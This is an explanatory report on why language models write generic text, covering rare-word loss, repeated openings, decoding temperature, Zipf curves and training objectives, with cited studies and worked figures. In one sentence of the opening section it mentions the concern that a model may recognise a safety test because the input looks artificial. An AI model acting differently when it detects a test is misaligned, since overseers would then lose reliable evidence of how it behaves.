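# Why language models produce generic text: missing rare words and repeated openings

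## How a language model turns probabilities into text

A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating that estimate and adding a little text each time. The result is usually fluent but often generic. Models use rare words less often than people do, and their answers to repeated requests for the same kind of text tend to begin alike.

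Missing rare words are easy to overlook in a single sentence. Suppose a person writes that a heron stood in the sedge below the weir, and a generic version says that a bird stood in the grass by the river. The generic version is accurate but leaves out the words a reader might have remembered. Real cases often lose more than memorable words. In an example on Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" page, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", which replaces a checkable fact with praise.

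Repeated openings are visible only across many outputs. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, had Google's assistant model Gemma-2-9B write 10,000 user requests and measured a repetition rate of 45.7%. Four of the five most repeated requests, 744 copies in total, open with "Summarize the main plot points of the novel" and name *Pride and Prejudice*. These four are two wordings with 372 copies each, because the model sometimes put the title in quotation marks and sometimes in asterisks.

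Developers want large numbers of such requests. Yin and colleagues wanted training data that needed no human writers. Others need realistic messages for safety tests. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a write-up from the Anthropic Fellows Program, addresses the concern that a model may recognise a test because the input does not look like something a person wrote.

### From scores to a written word

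Models read and write tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Common words usually have a token to themselves, while a rarer one like "sedge" may come in pieces ("sed", "ge"), and every piece has to come up in turn for the word to appear. At each step the network computes a score for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

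$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the person running the model can set. With $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities, called the next-token distribution. Suppose only four tokens could follow the words "The heron stood in the". The scores below are invented, and the percentages are calculated from them.

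| Next token | Score | $T = 0.6$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2.5 | 77.6% | 60.5% | 42.9% |
| grass | 1.6 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 27.4% |
| reeds | 0.7 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 17.4% |
| sedge | 0.0 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 12.3% |

The network outputs this distribution, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, picks a token from it. The rule may always take the most likely token, which here is "water". It may instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "sedge" comes up one time in twenty. Many rules also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which is called truncation. The chosen token is added to the text, and the network computes a new distribution over the whole vocabulary. This repeats until the text ends.

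A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, and the least likely token loses the largest share of its probability. At 0.6, the setting Yin and colleagues used, "sedge" keeps about a quarter of its original probability and "grass" keeps 70%. A temperature above 1 does the reverse.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its negative logarithm. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.03 for the middle column and 0.68 for the 0.6 column, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. The exponential of entropy, called the branching factor, is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of plausible next tokens. Here it drops from 2.8 to 2.0, although all four words remain possible.

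A text's probability is the product of the probabilities at its steps, each one conditional on everything before it. This is the chain rule:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so small differences at each step become large ones over the whole phrase. For example, if the eight words "Summarize the main plot points of the novel" are eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, the phrase opens about 6% of samples. Raising each probability to 0.9 increases that to about 43%.

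The most likely text is not typical of human writing. Suppose a writer uses the most predictable word 60% of the time. The chance of doing so twenty times in a row is about 1 in 27,000, so nearly all human passages contain some unlikely choices. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) plots the probabilities that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigned to the tokens in a human passage and in text produced by beam search. Beam search is a decoding method that searches for the continuation with the highest total probability. The human passage, a review of computer power supplies full of model numbers and wattages, mixed likely and unlikely tokens. The beam-search text stayed near the top of the probability scale and kept repeating "the current state-of-the-art in the field of computer vision".

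Log loss uses the same probabilities to score the model on text written by people. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so in the example the loss is 0.5 for "water" and 3.0 for "sedge". The model's log loss is the average of these losses over a body of human text, and lower is better. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, used its exponential, called perplexity, to test how well various models predict the messages real users send to chatbots.

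Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network to reduce log loss. If people use the four heron words at the rates in the middle column, those rates are the probabilities that give the lowest average loss. A model that gave "sedge" zero probability would incur an infinite loss the first time somebody wrote it. So the training objective favours giving a rare word the probability it has in human writing.

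### Why rare words add up

Under Zipf's law, popularised by the linguist George Zipf, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Words ranked 1,001 to 10,000 are each about a tenth as common as those ranked 101 to 1,000, but there are ten times as many of them, so the two groups make up about the same share of a text. Rare words therefore account for a substantial share of text collectively.

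In real text, word frequency falls somewhat faster among the rarest words than the idealised law predicts, but rare words still make up a large share of the text. In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) sorted the words of 1,000 human-written web documents by Zipf frequency, the base-ten logarithm of how often a word occurs per billion words. A word at 4 occurs once in 100,000 words, and a word at 3 occurs once in a million. Words between 3 and 4 made up 8.1% of the running text, those between 2 and 3 made up 2.5%, and rarer ones made up 0.9%. The rare-word share, the fraction of running words below 4, was therefore 11.5%, or 11.9% under a counting rule that also keeps numbers and hyphenated forms. If rare words occurred independently, only about one twenty-word sentence in eleven would contain none.

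This is even more true of whole sentences. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about a pond in Parc Lafontaine full of Diet Coke, which has probably never appeared before but which any English speaker accepts. Speakers constantly produce new sentences, and together these one-off sentences hold a large part of the total probability.

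A Zipf-like curve is weak evidence that a text resembles human writing. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) derives one from random typing, in which each letter or space is struck independently. Random strings also have a long tail of rare "words" and a vocabulary that grows more slowly than the text. A model's output could follow a curve of the right general shape and still have too few rare words, so their share has to be counted directly.

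### Three stages at which probability can go missing

A language model can be right to give a rare word a low probability. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested a set of models on grammatical sentences with progressively rarer words and found that the log-probability per word fell steadily in every model, by an average of 2.58 points from the most common band to the rarest. A perfect model would also show a decline. The problem arises when a word's chance of appearing drops below the rate at which people use it, which can happen at three stages.

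A language model first learns, during pretraining, to continue text from an enormous collection, most of it from the web, using maximum likelihood. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The training objective favours correct probabilities, but a finite network trained on finite data may not learn them. LeBrun and colleagues tested this with an artificial language generated by another model, which let them compute the true probabilities. The models they trained on it gave new sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences.

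Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on human preferences between answers, and on rewards for answers that score well. The aim is no longer to match the spread of human text. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern Branwen describes how generative models lose much of the variety in their responses after such training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen answers to each request from successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The two assistants that had completed post-training kept 34% and 38% of the base model's variety. Every version used the same decoding settings, so the difference comes from the models themselves.

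Decoding, the last stage, can keep a word out of the text even if both kinds of training preserved it. A low temperature makes "sedge" rarer, and truncation can rule it out.

One decoding rule always takes the most likely token. Under random drawing, by contrast, a word with a 5% chance appears 5% of the time. The popular explanation for generic text treats the three stages as one. Wikipedia's page describes a "regression to the mean" in which statistically rare facts give way to statistically common descriptions, and Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing* repeats this account. In its everyday form, the explanation is that the model picks the most likely word, which is accurate for the first rule but not for random drawing.

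When Yang and Pan changed only the decoding rule of a single trained GPT-2, its rare-word share ranged from 0.00 to 1.27 times the human rate. The rare words were therefore available in the model all along, although Holtzman and colleagues found that unrestricted sampling from GPT-2 produced incoherent text. Yang and Pan compared GPT-2 with ELF, a model that refines all the words of a text at once and chooses individual words only at the final step. Changing ELF's settings and size moved its rare-word share only between 0.33 and 0.65 times the human rate. One of its summaries included the words "New Barcelona president Neyll has resigned", with an invented name in place of a real, rare one.

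Everyday observations seldom let us separate the effects of training and decoding this cleanly. The *Pride and Prejudice* requests came from an assistant model at a temperature of 0.6, so post-training and decoding could each have contributed, and the count of 744 doesn't show how much each did. Narrow openings also occur in models that aren't assistants. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b from a base model, on real users' messages, to imitate users instead of answering them. In simulated conversations it began so many messages with "I", "You" or "Here" that the researchers blocked it from starting with those words.

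### Generic vocabulary, phrasing and content

The simplest way for text to be generic is to use fewer distinct words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted 46,260 distinct words in 8 million words of model-written text, against 122,758 in the same amount of human text. The size of the gap depends on how much text is counted. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that, as the amount of text increases, vocabulary grows much faster in human writing than in the output of any model it compared.

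Phrasing can be stale even when no single word stands out. In the same 8-million-word samples, 89% of the four-word sequences in the human text were distinct, compared with 69% in the model text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each assistant model had its own characteristic phrases, while the phrases that stood out for base models were mostly made of words like "the" and "to". This suggests that stock phrases may come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

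Models' stories can also be alike in content. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared human stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts with stories that models wrote from the same prompts, and found the models' plots consistently more alike. Variety in wording can rise while variety in content falls. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that from the base model to one Olmo assistant, the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Their wording measure doesn't account for how common the words are, so a model could score well by rearranging ordinary vocabulary.

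The rest of this report focuses mainly on rare words and openings, which are easier to trace than plots because both depend on the probability of particular tokens at particular steps.

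## Measuring a model's vocabulary against human writing

The simplest measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. Tokens here are whole words, unlike the tokens a language model reads. The sentence "the heron stood in the water and the heron watched the water" has twelve words, seven of them distinct, so its ratio is 7/12, or about 0.58.

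### How text length distorts the ratio

Each half of that sentence has five distinct words out of six, a ratio of 0.83. The whole sentence has a far lower ratio because the second half mostly reuses words from the first. The same happens in longer texts, where words like "the" keep recurring and new words appear less and less often.

With real texts, the effect can reverse a comparison. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* compares a memoir by ChatGPT with the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American historian's autobiography. The paper also gives counts for its two 8-million-word samples.

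| Text | Running words | Distinct words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memoir | 31,147 | 2,316 | 0.074 |
| *The Education of Henry Adams* (opening) | 31,002 | 4,666 | 0.151 |
| Large model-written sample | 8,000,005 | 46,260 | 0.006 |
| Large human sample | 8,000,010 | 122,758 | 0.015 |

The human writing has the larger vocabulary when texts of equal length are compared, by a factor of 2.0 for the books and 2.7 for the large samples. The ChatGPT memoir's ratio is almost five times that of the large human sample, but that comparison doesn't account for length.

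The moving-average type-token ratio removes the effect of length by measuring stretches of the same size. The researcher picks a window size, often fifty words, and calculates the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end. The score is the average over all the windows. With a six-word window, the heron sentence has seven windows. Six of them contain five distinct words and one contains six, so the score is 0.86.

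A moving average misses repetition over distances longer than its window. If a text consists of fifty different words copied out a hundred times, every fifty-word window gets a perfect score of 1, although the 5,000-word text has a vocabulary of only fifty. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) avoided moving averages for this reason. The study pooled a model's responses to 10,000 different inputs, drew 40,000 words, word pairs or word triples at random, and calculated the share that were distinct. This keeps the sample size fixed and counts repetition between texts.

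### The slope of the Zipf curve

A ratio of distinct words gives no information about how common those words are. Replacing every "sedge" with "heather" leaves it unchanged. The Zipf curve does include frequency. Researchers rank the words of a text from most to least common and plot frequency against rank, with both axes logarithmic. Under Zipf's law the points lie close to a straight line:

$$\log f(r) = c - \alpha \log r$$

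Here $f(r)$ is the frequency of the word at rank $r$, $c$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ is the steepness of the line. When $\alpha$ is larger, frequency falls faster with rank, so the most common words make up more of the text.

Yang and Pan fitted this line to the 5,000 most frequent words in each collection. The steepness was 0.986 for human web documents and 1.227 for text from ELF-B, the smallest version of ELF they tested in full. A word at rank 1,000 is therefore about 1/94 as frequent as a word at rank 10 in the human text, and about 1/284 as frequent in ELF-B's text.

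The steepness depends on which words the researcher includes in the fit. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* fitted the line to every word, including those that occur only once, and found a steepness of 1.59 for the large human sample and 1.97 for the model sample. Its human figure is higher than Yang and Pan's for ELF, so slopes are comparable only when the fitting method is the same.

The slope alone can also mislead, because a shallower slope normally suggests a richer vocabulary but can also appear when the vocabulary shrinks. Model collapse is the deterioration that occurs when developers train each new model on text from earlier models. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) followed Meta's LLaMA-2 through ten generations of this process. The slope fell from 1.07 to 0.82 while the number of different words in use halved, from 28,412 to 14,209. A small vocabulary produces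 a shallow slope if the model uses its words evenly.

### Counting words in each Zipf band

Measuring the share of words in each frequency band shows where a vocabulary falls short. Yang and Pan split each text at the spaces, stripped the punctuation, and kept strings of two or more letters. They looked up each word's Zipf frequency in wordfreq, a public library of word frequencies, and calculated the percentage of running words in each band. ELF generated 1,000 texts at each of three sizes, without a prompt. The human texts were 1,000 documents from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to train ELF, cut to the same maximum length.

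| Zipf frequency | ELF-B (105M parameters) | ELF-M (342M) | ELF-L (652M) | Human | ELF-L relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and above | 20.60% | 20.62% | 21.02% | 20.38% | 1.03× |
| 5 to 7 | 53.07% | 51.59% | 48.13% | 46.20% | 1.04× |
| 4 to 5 | 20.81% | 20.69% | 22.64% | 21.27% | 1.06× |
| 3 to 4 | 3.14% | 4.93% | 5.82% | 8.12% | 0.72× |
| 2 to 3 | 0.44% | 0.68% | 0.80% | 2.51% | 0.32× |
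| Below 2 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.86% | 0.30× |
| Not in the word list | 1.67% | 1.25% | 1.35% | 0.66% | 2.05× |

ELF-L uses common words at almost the human rate but the rarest words at 0.30 times that rate. The share of words in its three rare bands is 4.6 percentage points lower than in human text. Common words gain 3.9 of those points, and strings that are not in the word list gain the other 0.7. Common words already make up 88% of human text, so the extra 3.9 points raise their share by only about 4%. The same shift removes more than two thirds of the words below a Zipf frequency of 3.

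ELF loses rare words because it averages competing candidates until its final step, and the average tends to land on the more common word. With larger models, the share between 3 and 4 rose from 3.1% to 5.8%, but the share in the rarest band did not change. The two larger models also ran for 64 refinement steps, compared with 32 for ELF-B, so size may not account for all of that rise.

ELF's training data included the human documents that Yang and Pan describe as held out. This overlap should have made the human word frequencies easier for ELF to match, so it can't explain the model's shortfall in rare words. The choice of word list doesn't explain the shortfall either. When Yang and Pan defined common words as the 5,000 most frequent in the human documents and filtered out degenerate texts, 12.4% of the human words fell outside that list, compared with 6.6% of ELF-B's.

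The loss is larger when the model has to supply more of the text itself. Yang and Pan found little loss in translation from German, where ELF could carry names and unusual terms over from the source. In its news summaries, 3.5% of the proper names appeared in neither the article nor the word list, compared with 0.8% in summaries written by people.

### Why perplexity and entropy missed the loss

Developers usually check generated text with broader statistics, and two of the most common gave little sign of ELF's missing words. One is perplexity. To measure it, researchers have an established model, often GPT-2, score the new model's writing, and they treat a low perplexity as a sign of fluency. But rare words have low probability, so leaving them out lowers the perplexity. In the earlier heron example, "sedge" adds a loss of 3.0 and "water" adds 0.5, so a model that always writes "water" gets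 the better score. Repetition also lowers perplexity, because a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared.

When Yang and Pan raised the number of refinement steps in ELF-B from 16 to 32, perplexity improved from 44.5 to 24.2, but the rare-word share fell from 7.1% to 3.8% and the share of repeated four-word sequences rose from 0.6% to 2.8%. Part of the fall in rare words is an improvement, because more than half of the rare words at 16 steps were in texts with many invented strings. The rise in repetition makes the text worse. At 64 steps, with less random noise added at each step, perplexity improved again to 19.0, but repetition rose to 7.6%.

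Perplexity is still somewhat informative. After Yang and Pan removed texts with unusually many invented strings or repetitions, the human documents had a perplexity of 16.7 and ELF-B's texts had 26.5. The human documents had the better, lower score despite containing more rare words, probably because people's rare words fit their context. But perplexity can mislead developers who use it to choose between settings of one model, since the setting with the best score may produce the most repetition.

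The other statistic is unigram entropy, the entropy of a text's overall word frequencies, which depends mostly on common words. Suppose the 0.6% of running words missing from ELF's rarest band were all words that occur once in ten million, and ELF replaced them with words that occur once in a thousand. The entropy would fall by about 0.06, which is less than 1% of the total of around 7 for English text. A drop that small is easy to overlook, and Yang and Pan found that ELF's unigram entropy looked normal even though its Zipf curve was much steeper than the human one.

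### Why studies of variety disagree

Researchers using other measures disagree about whether models or people have the more varied vocabulary. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, found that models did. They asked 240 people to write an essay on whether it is better to have broad knowledge or to specialise, a question from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. They gave the same question thirty times to each of four ChatGPT models. They then calculated the moving average with a fifty-word window, counting different forms of a word as one.

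The people used about 38.5 distinct words per window, and all eight human groups, from school leavers to people with doctorates and including native and non-native speakers, scored between 38.3 and 38.7. The models' averages ranged from 41.3 for GPT-3.5 to 45.0 for o4-mini. The models' essays were 70% longer on average, but the moving average corrects for that. Kendro and colleagues point out that they paid participants a flat fee, so some may have hurried. The study measured variety only within each essay, so a model that used the same phrases in all thirty answers would not score lower.

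Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for individual models in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*. They compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with versions by six open models from 2023 (four sizes of LLaMA, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B). They gave each model the headline and the first three words of the original paragraph. They then used a computer grammar of English to identify the lexical entries in each text. A lexical entry is a word in one particular grammatical use. For example, "law" followed by a clause stating its content, as in "the law that energy is conserved", is a separate entry from "law" as an ordinary noun.

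Zamaraeva and colleagues report that the journalists used roughly twice as many lexical entries as any one model. However, that comparison counts only the entries that one side used and the other did not. The journalists used 5,302 entries absent from the largest LLaMA's text, and that LLaMA used 2,745 absent from the journalists' text. Including the entries that both used would lower the ratio. The samples also contained equal numbers of sentences, and the journalists wrote longer sentences, so their sample had more words in which a rare entry could appear.

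The result changed when the researchers drew the same number of sentences from all six models together. The pooled models then had 2,398 entries that the journalists lacked, and the journalists had 1,721 that the models lacked. Many people wrote the newspaper's text, so comparing it with one model is like comparing many writers with one. Each model's vocabulary was narrow, but the six vocabularies differed enough that together they had more entries than the journalists' vocabulary.

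Models repeat themselves more in their phrasing than in their vocabulary. In its large samples, *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* counted "one of the most" 2,787 times in the model-written text and 870 times in the human text. The Zipf curve for the model sample was 1.2 times as steep as the human one for single words and 2.1 times as steep for four-word sequences. The two books differ in the same way. The most frequent three-word phrase in the Adams excerpt, "he could not", occurs 22 times, while "as an AI" occurs 110 times in ChatGPT's memoir.

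The human and model texts in the large samples were not written to the same prompts, so differences in subject matter may explain some of the gap between their curves. The model curve was still steeper after the study excluded words and phrases that occurred only once, so misspellings and other one-off strings do not explain the gap.

The kind of writing also affects the result. Guo and colleagues tested six assistant models on several tasks. When the models continued stories from r/WritingPrompts, they repeated words and short phrases more than the human writers did. When they wrote the next line of an everyday conversation, they repeated themselves less than the human writers did. The human conversations came from scripted dialogues for people learning English, which use a deliberately limited vocabulary, and the models often moved the conversations to more complex topics.

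These results are compatible, because a model can vary its words within each text and still use few rare words overall. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed both in the same documents in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* They had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human documents, from forum answers to scientific papers, while keeping the meaning. A ninth collection paired people's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions.

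Within individual documents, the models had the higher type-token ratio. Some of the rewrites were shorter than the originals, which alone raises the ratio, but the rewritten forum answers were about as long as the human ones. Huang and colleagues then ranked the words across each whole collection and fitted one slope to the 2,000 most common words and another to the rest. Among common words, the models' slope was shallower in eight of the nine collections, so the models used common words more evenly. Beyond rank 2,000, their slope was steeper in all nine. In the forum answers, word frequency falls about 44-fold between the 2,000th and 20,000th words in the human text (a slope of 1.65) and 71-fold in the model text (a slope of 1.85).

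In their examples, the models replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", and used more synonyms for each meaning. They also used fewer specialised words such as "noncoding" and fewer emotional ones such as "humiliated". Alternating between "important" and "significant" raises the score of a fifty-word window without adding any rare words. If the model makes the same substitutions in thousands of documents, the collection still has a small vocabulary and familiar phrases. These substitutions could explain both Kendro and colleagues' higher scores within essays and the smaller vocabulary of the 8-million-word model sample.

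The rewriting task may understate the shortage, since the model could copy rare words from each original. The pattern also held for two other model families and at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, each tested on three of the collections.

### What a fair comparison needs

A vocabulary comparison should use human and model texts from the same genre and, where possible, written in response to the same prompts. The scripted dialogues show that models can easily look varied when the human sample is restricted. The prompts should also give people and models the same material to copy from, because a model that rewrites or translates a text can reuse its rare words.

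The human and model samples should contain the same total number of words. Matching the number of sentences or documents is not enough, since their lengths may differ. Detecting vocabulary or phrasing repeated across texts also requires pooling many texts, because a moving average within each text misses repetition between them.

The human sample needs several authors. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the grammatical profiles of twelve journalists and found that the journalists differed more from one another than from the models, while the models differed little among themselves. A comparison with one person therefore depends heavily on who that person is, and Henry Adams was an unusually accomplished writer. However, a large group of authors together uses more words than any one of them would. Reporting results for individual authors as well as the group shows whether a model's vocabulary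 is narrower than a typical person's or only narrower than the group's combined vocabulary.

Human and model text also need the same counting rule. In the same 1,000 human documents, Yang and Pan found that 0.66% of words were missing from the word list when they counted only alphabetic words, and 1.14% when they also counted numbers and hyphenated forms. That 0.48-percentage-point difference is about 70% as large as the excess of unlisted strings in ELF-L's output.

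Researchers should state the decoding rule, since changing that rule alone can move GPT-2's share of rare words from zero to above the human rate. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and truncation for their main comparison, and found that a higher temperature increased the variety of words in stories. Kendro and colleagues left ChatGPT's temperature at its default, so their results describe the assistants as people ordinarily use them and don't show how varied the models would be under other settings.

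## What maximum-likelihood training does to the probability of rare words

Pretraining can leave a model assigning too little probability to rare words, even before a decoding rule selects any tokens. Finite data and the way the training software updates the network can both cause this, though the training objective itself does not. How much these two causes matter in the largest models is still uncertain.

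### Where training settles

After each prediction, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each score rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. If token $k$ is the one that occurred, the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the softmax formula at $T = 1$ turns that into:

$$\ell = -u_k + \log \sum_j e^{u_j}$$

Raising the score $u_i$ changes the second term at a rate of $p_i$, the probability of token $i$. It changes the first term at a rate of −1 if $i$ is the token that occurred, and otherwise not at all. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the outcome:

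$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other token. In the simplest form of training, the program multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the score.

Suppose people continue "The heron stood in the" with "sedge" 5% of the time, and the model already gives it a probability of 5%. Each time "sedge" occurs, its gradient is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, so its score rises by 0.95 times the learning rate. Each time another word occurs, the gradient is 0.05 and the score falls by 0.05 times the learning rate. Over twenty occurrences of the phrase, "sedge" follows once on average, so the nineteen falls total 0.95 and cancel the one rise. If the model gave "sedge" only 2%, the rise would be 0.98 and the falls would total 0.38, so the score would increase. At 10%, the rise would be 0.90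 and the falls would total 1.90, so the score would decrease.

Real text seldom repeats a context exactly, so a network computes its scores from parameters that all contexts share. In many networks, one of these parameters is a bias for each token, a number added to the token's score in every context. The gradient of the bias is the average of $p_i - y_i$ over the training text. It is zero only when the token's average predicted probability equals its frequency:

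$$\bar{p}_i = f_i$$

This condition fixes the total probability a token receives across contexts, but not how that probability is distributed among them. A model that gave "sedge" its overall frequency after every context, whether or not the context mentioned herons, would satisfy it. To lower the loss further, the model has to learn which contexts make the word more likely.

Log loss also penalizes giving a rare word too little probability more than giving it too much. In the heron example, cutting "sedge" from 5% to 0.5% and adding the difference to "water" raises the average loss by 0.072. Moving the same 4.5 percentage points from "water" to "sedge" raises it by only 0.015. Because a model can therefore score well only if it covers what people write, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) follows earlier work in using log loss on human text to measure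 diversity.

The objective alone therefore does not favour common words. But the loss is averaged over running text, so even large errors in the probabilities of rare words add little to the total. Words below a Zipf frequency of 3 make up 3.4% of the running text in Yang and Pan's human documents. Suppose a model gave all of these words half their proper probability and raised the probabilities of all other words proportionally to make up the difference. If rare words were equally likely at every point in the text, the average loss would rise by only about 0.007 per word.

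Models also learn rare tokens last. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) assigned each token a learning time and found that it increased steadily as tokens became rarer. By contrast, models learn how often each token occurs overall almost at once. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) examined saved intermediate versions of Pythia, a family of open base models. They found that the last layer reflected word frequencies very early in training, before most of the parameters had begun to approach their final values. The two findings are consistent if a model learns how common "sedge" is long before it learns when to use it.

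### Items that appear only once

Some words and names are so rare that even a huge collection contains them once or not at all. The share of the data made up of singletons, items that appear exactly once, estimates how often the next item will be completely new. This works because if we remove one item at random, it is new relative to the remaining data exactly when it was a singleton. The statistician I. J. Good published this method, called the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953.

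Cao and colleagues use a classic result to show how the singleton share shrinks as data grows. Suppose the probability of the item at rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the steepness of the Zipf curve. In $m$ draws, the item appears exactly once with probability $m p_i (1-p_i)^{m-1}$. This is largest for items whose probability is near $1/m$, because commoner items appear several times and rarer ones usually don't appear. Items with a probability near $1/m$ have ranks around $m^{1/\alpha}$, and their number grows in proportion to that rank. Dividing by $m$ gives the expected share:

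$$\frac{E[K_{m,1}]}{m} = C_\alpha\, m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

$K_{m,1}$ is the number of singletons, and $C_\alpha$ depends only on the steepness. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of rare items. With the constant filled in, it gives these shares:

| Items in the training data | $\alpha = 1.1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32% | 0.94% |
| 1 billion | 17% | 0.094% |
| 1 trillion | 9% | 0.0094% |

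At a steepness $\alpha$ of 1.5, a thousand times more data cuts the singleton share by a factor of ten. At 1.1, the same increase cuts it by slightly less than half, and a tenfold cut would take about a hundred billion times more data. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and extra data barely reduces the share.

Cao and colleagues measured a steepness of 0.92 for Wikipedia text, 1.11 for stories from r/WritingPrompts and 1.5 for solutions to programming problems. They fitted these slopes to the 5,000 most frequent items in each collection, but singletons come from the far end of the curve, where word frequency falls faster. In Huang and colleagues' human forum answers, the slope beyond rank 2,000 was 1.65. At that steepness, a thousandfold increase in data would cut the singleton share about fifteenfold. The very slow decline is therefore probably too pessimistic an estimate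 for single words.

LeBrun and colleagues applied the Good–Turing estimate to web text and found that, even after ten million sequences of three or more words, the chance that the next one was new remained substantial. A model whose training data includes every word will still be given mostly contexts that were not in that data.

A model that simply stored counts would give every unseen item zero probability and every singleton a probability of $1/m$. At a steepness of 1.1, the Good–Turing formula puts the average true probability of a singleton at about an eleventh of that. The model would therefore greatly overestimate the probability of the rare items it happened to see, while estimating common items accurately. Its errors would move probability from unseen rare items to the rare items it saw, not from rare items to common ones.

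Neural networks avoid the worst of this because they share what they learn between similar contexts and can build an unseen word from familiar pieces, but some of the problem remains. Cao and colleagues use the singleton share to model how errors build up during generation once a language model has produced a token that was rare in its training data.

### Where the missing probability goes

LeBrun and colleagues made their artificial language by training a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million web sentences and sampling sentences from it, each with a known probability. They then trained new models on a million of these sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. The error on a sentence is the logarithm of the probability the new model gives it minus the logarithm of its true probability.

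Part of the result is mathematically certain. Averaged over sentences from the true language, this error equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. Any imperfect model therefore gives the sentences of its language too little probability on average. The experiment adds the pattern of the shortfall and where the missing probability went.

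By about the fifth pass through the data, GPT-2's probabilities for its training sentences were almost exactly right, for rare and common sentences alike, but its probabilities for unseen sentences remained too low. Training on 30 million sentences reduced this shortfall, but the improvement levelled off. The shortfall was larger for rarer sentences, partly because long sentences are usually improbable and small errors multiply over their length. However, the error on long sentences was larger than the average error per token would produce.

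To find the missing probability, the researchers damaged the test sentences with up to thirty random edits each. Each edit swapped two tokens, or deleted, inserted or replaced one. The researchers scored 15 million damaged sentences and found that the model gave too much probability to heavily damaged sentences but did not overestimate common ones. For next tokens, this is as if a thousand words that make no sense after "The heron stood in the", such as "Tuesday", each received 0.005%. Together they would receive 5%, as much as "sedge".

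LeBrun and colleagues conclude that the models spread probability too evenly, which differs from the usual picture of a model that prefers safe, common choices. Under unrestricted random sampling, a model with this flaw would write too many odd words, not too few rare ones. That agrees with Yang and Pan's finding that GPT-2 could exceed the human rate of rare words.

The artificial language is probably less structured than a human one. It also came from the same kind of network as most of the models trained on it, which should make it easier to learn. The models were small by current standards. The experiment measured probabilities for whole sentences, so its results don't show the error on individual words. If a model gave every token in a twenty-token sentence 95% of its proper probability, the sentence would get only 36% of its proper probability, although no single word would be badly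 underestimated.

*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) makes the comparison for single words. Psychologists had asked at least 100 people to supply the next word for each of 3,085 sentence beginnings. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". Jacobs and Grobol looked up the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the same answers.

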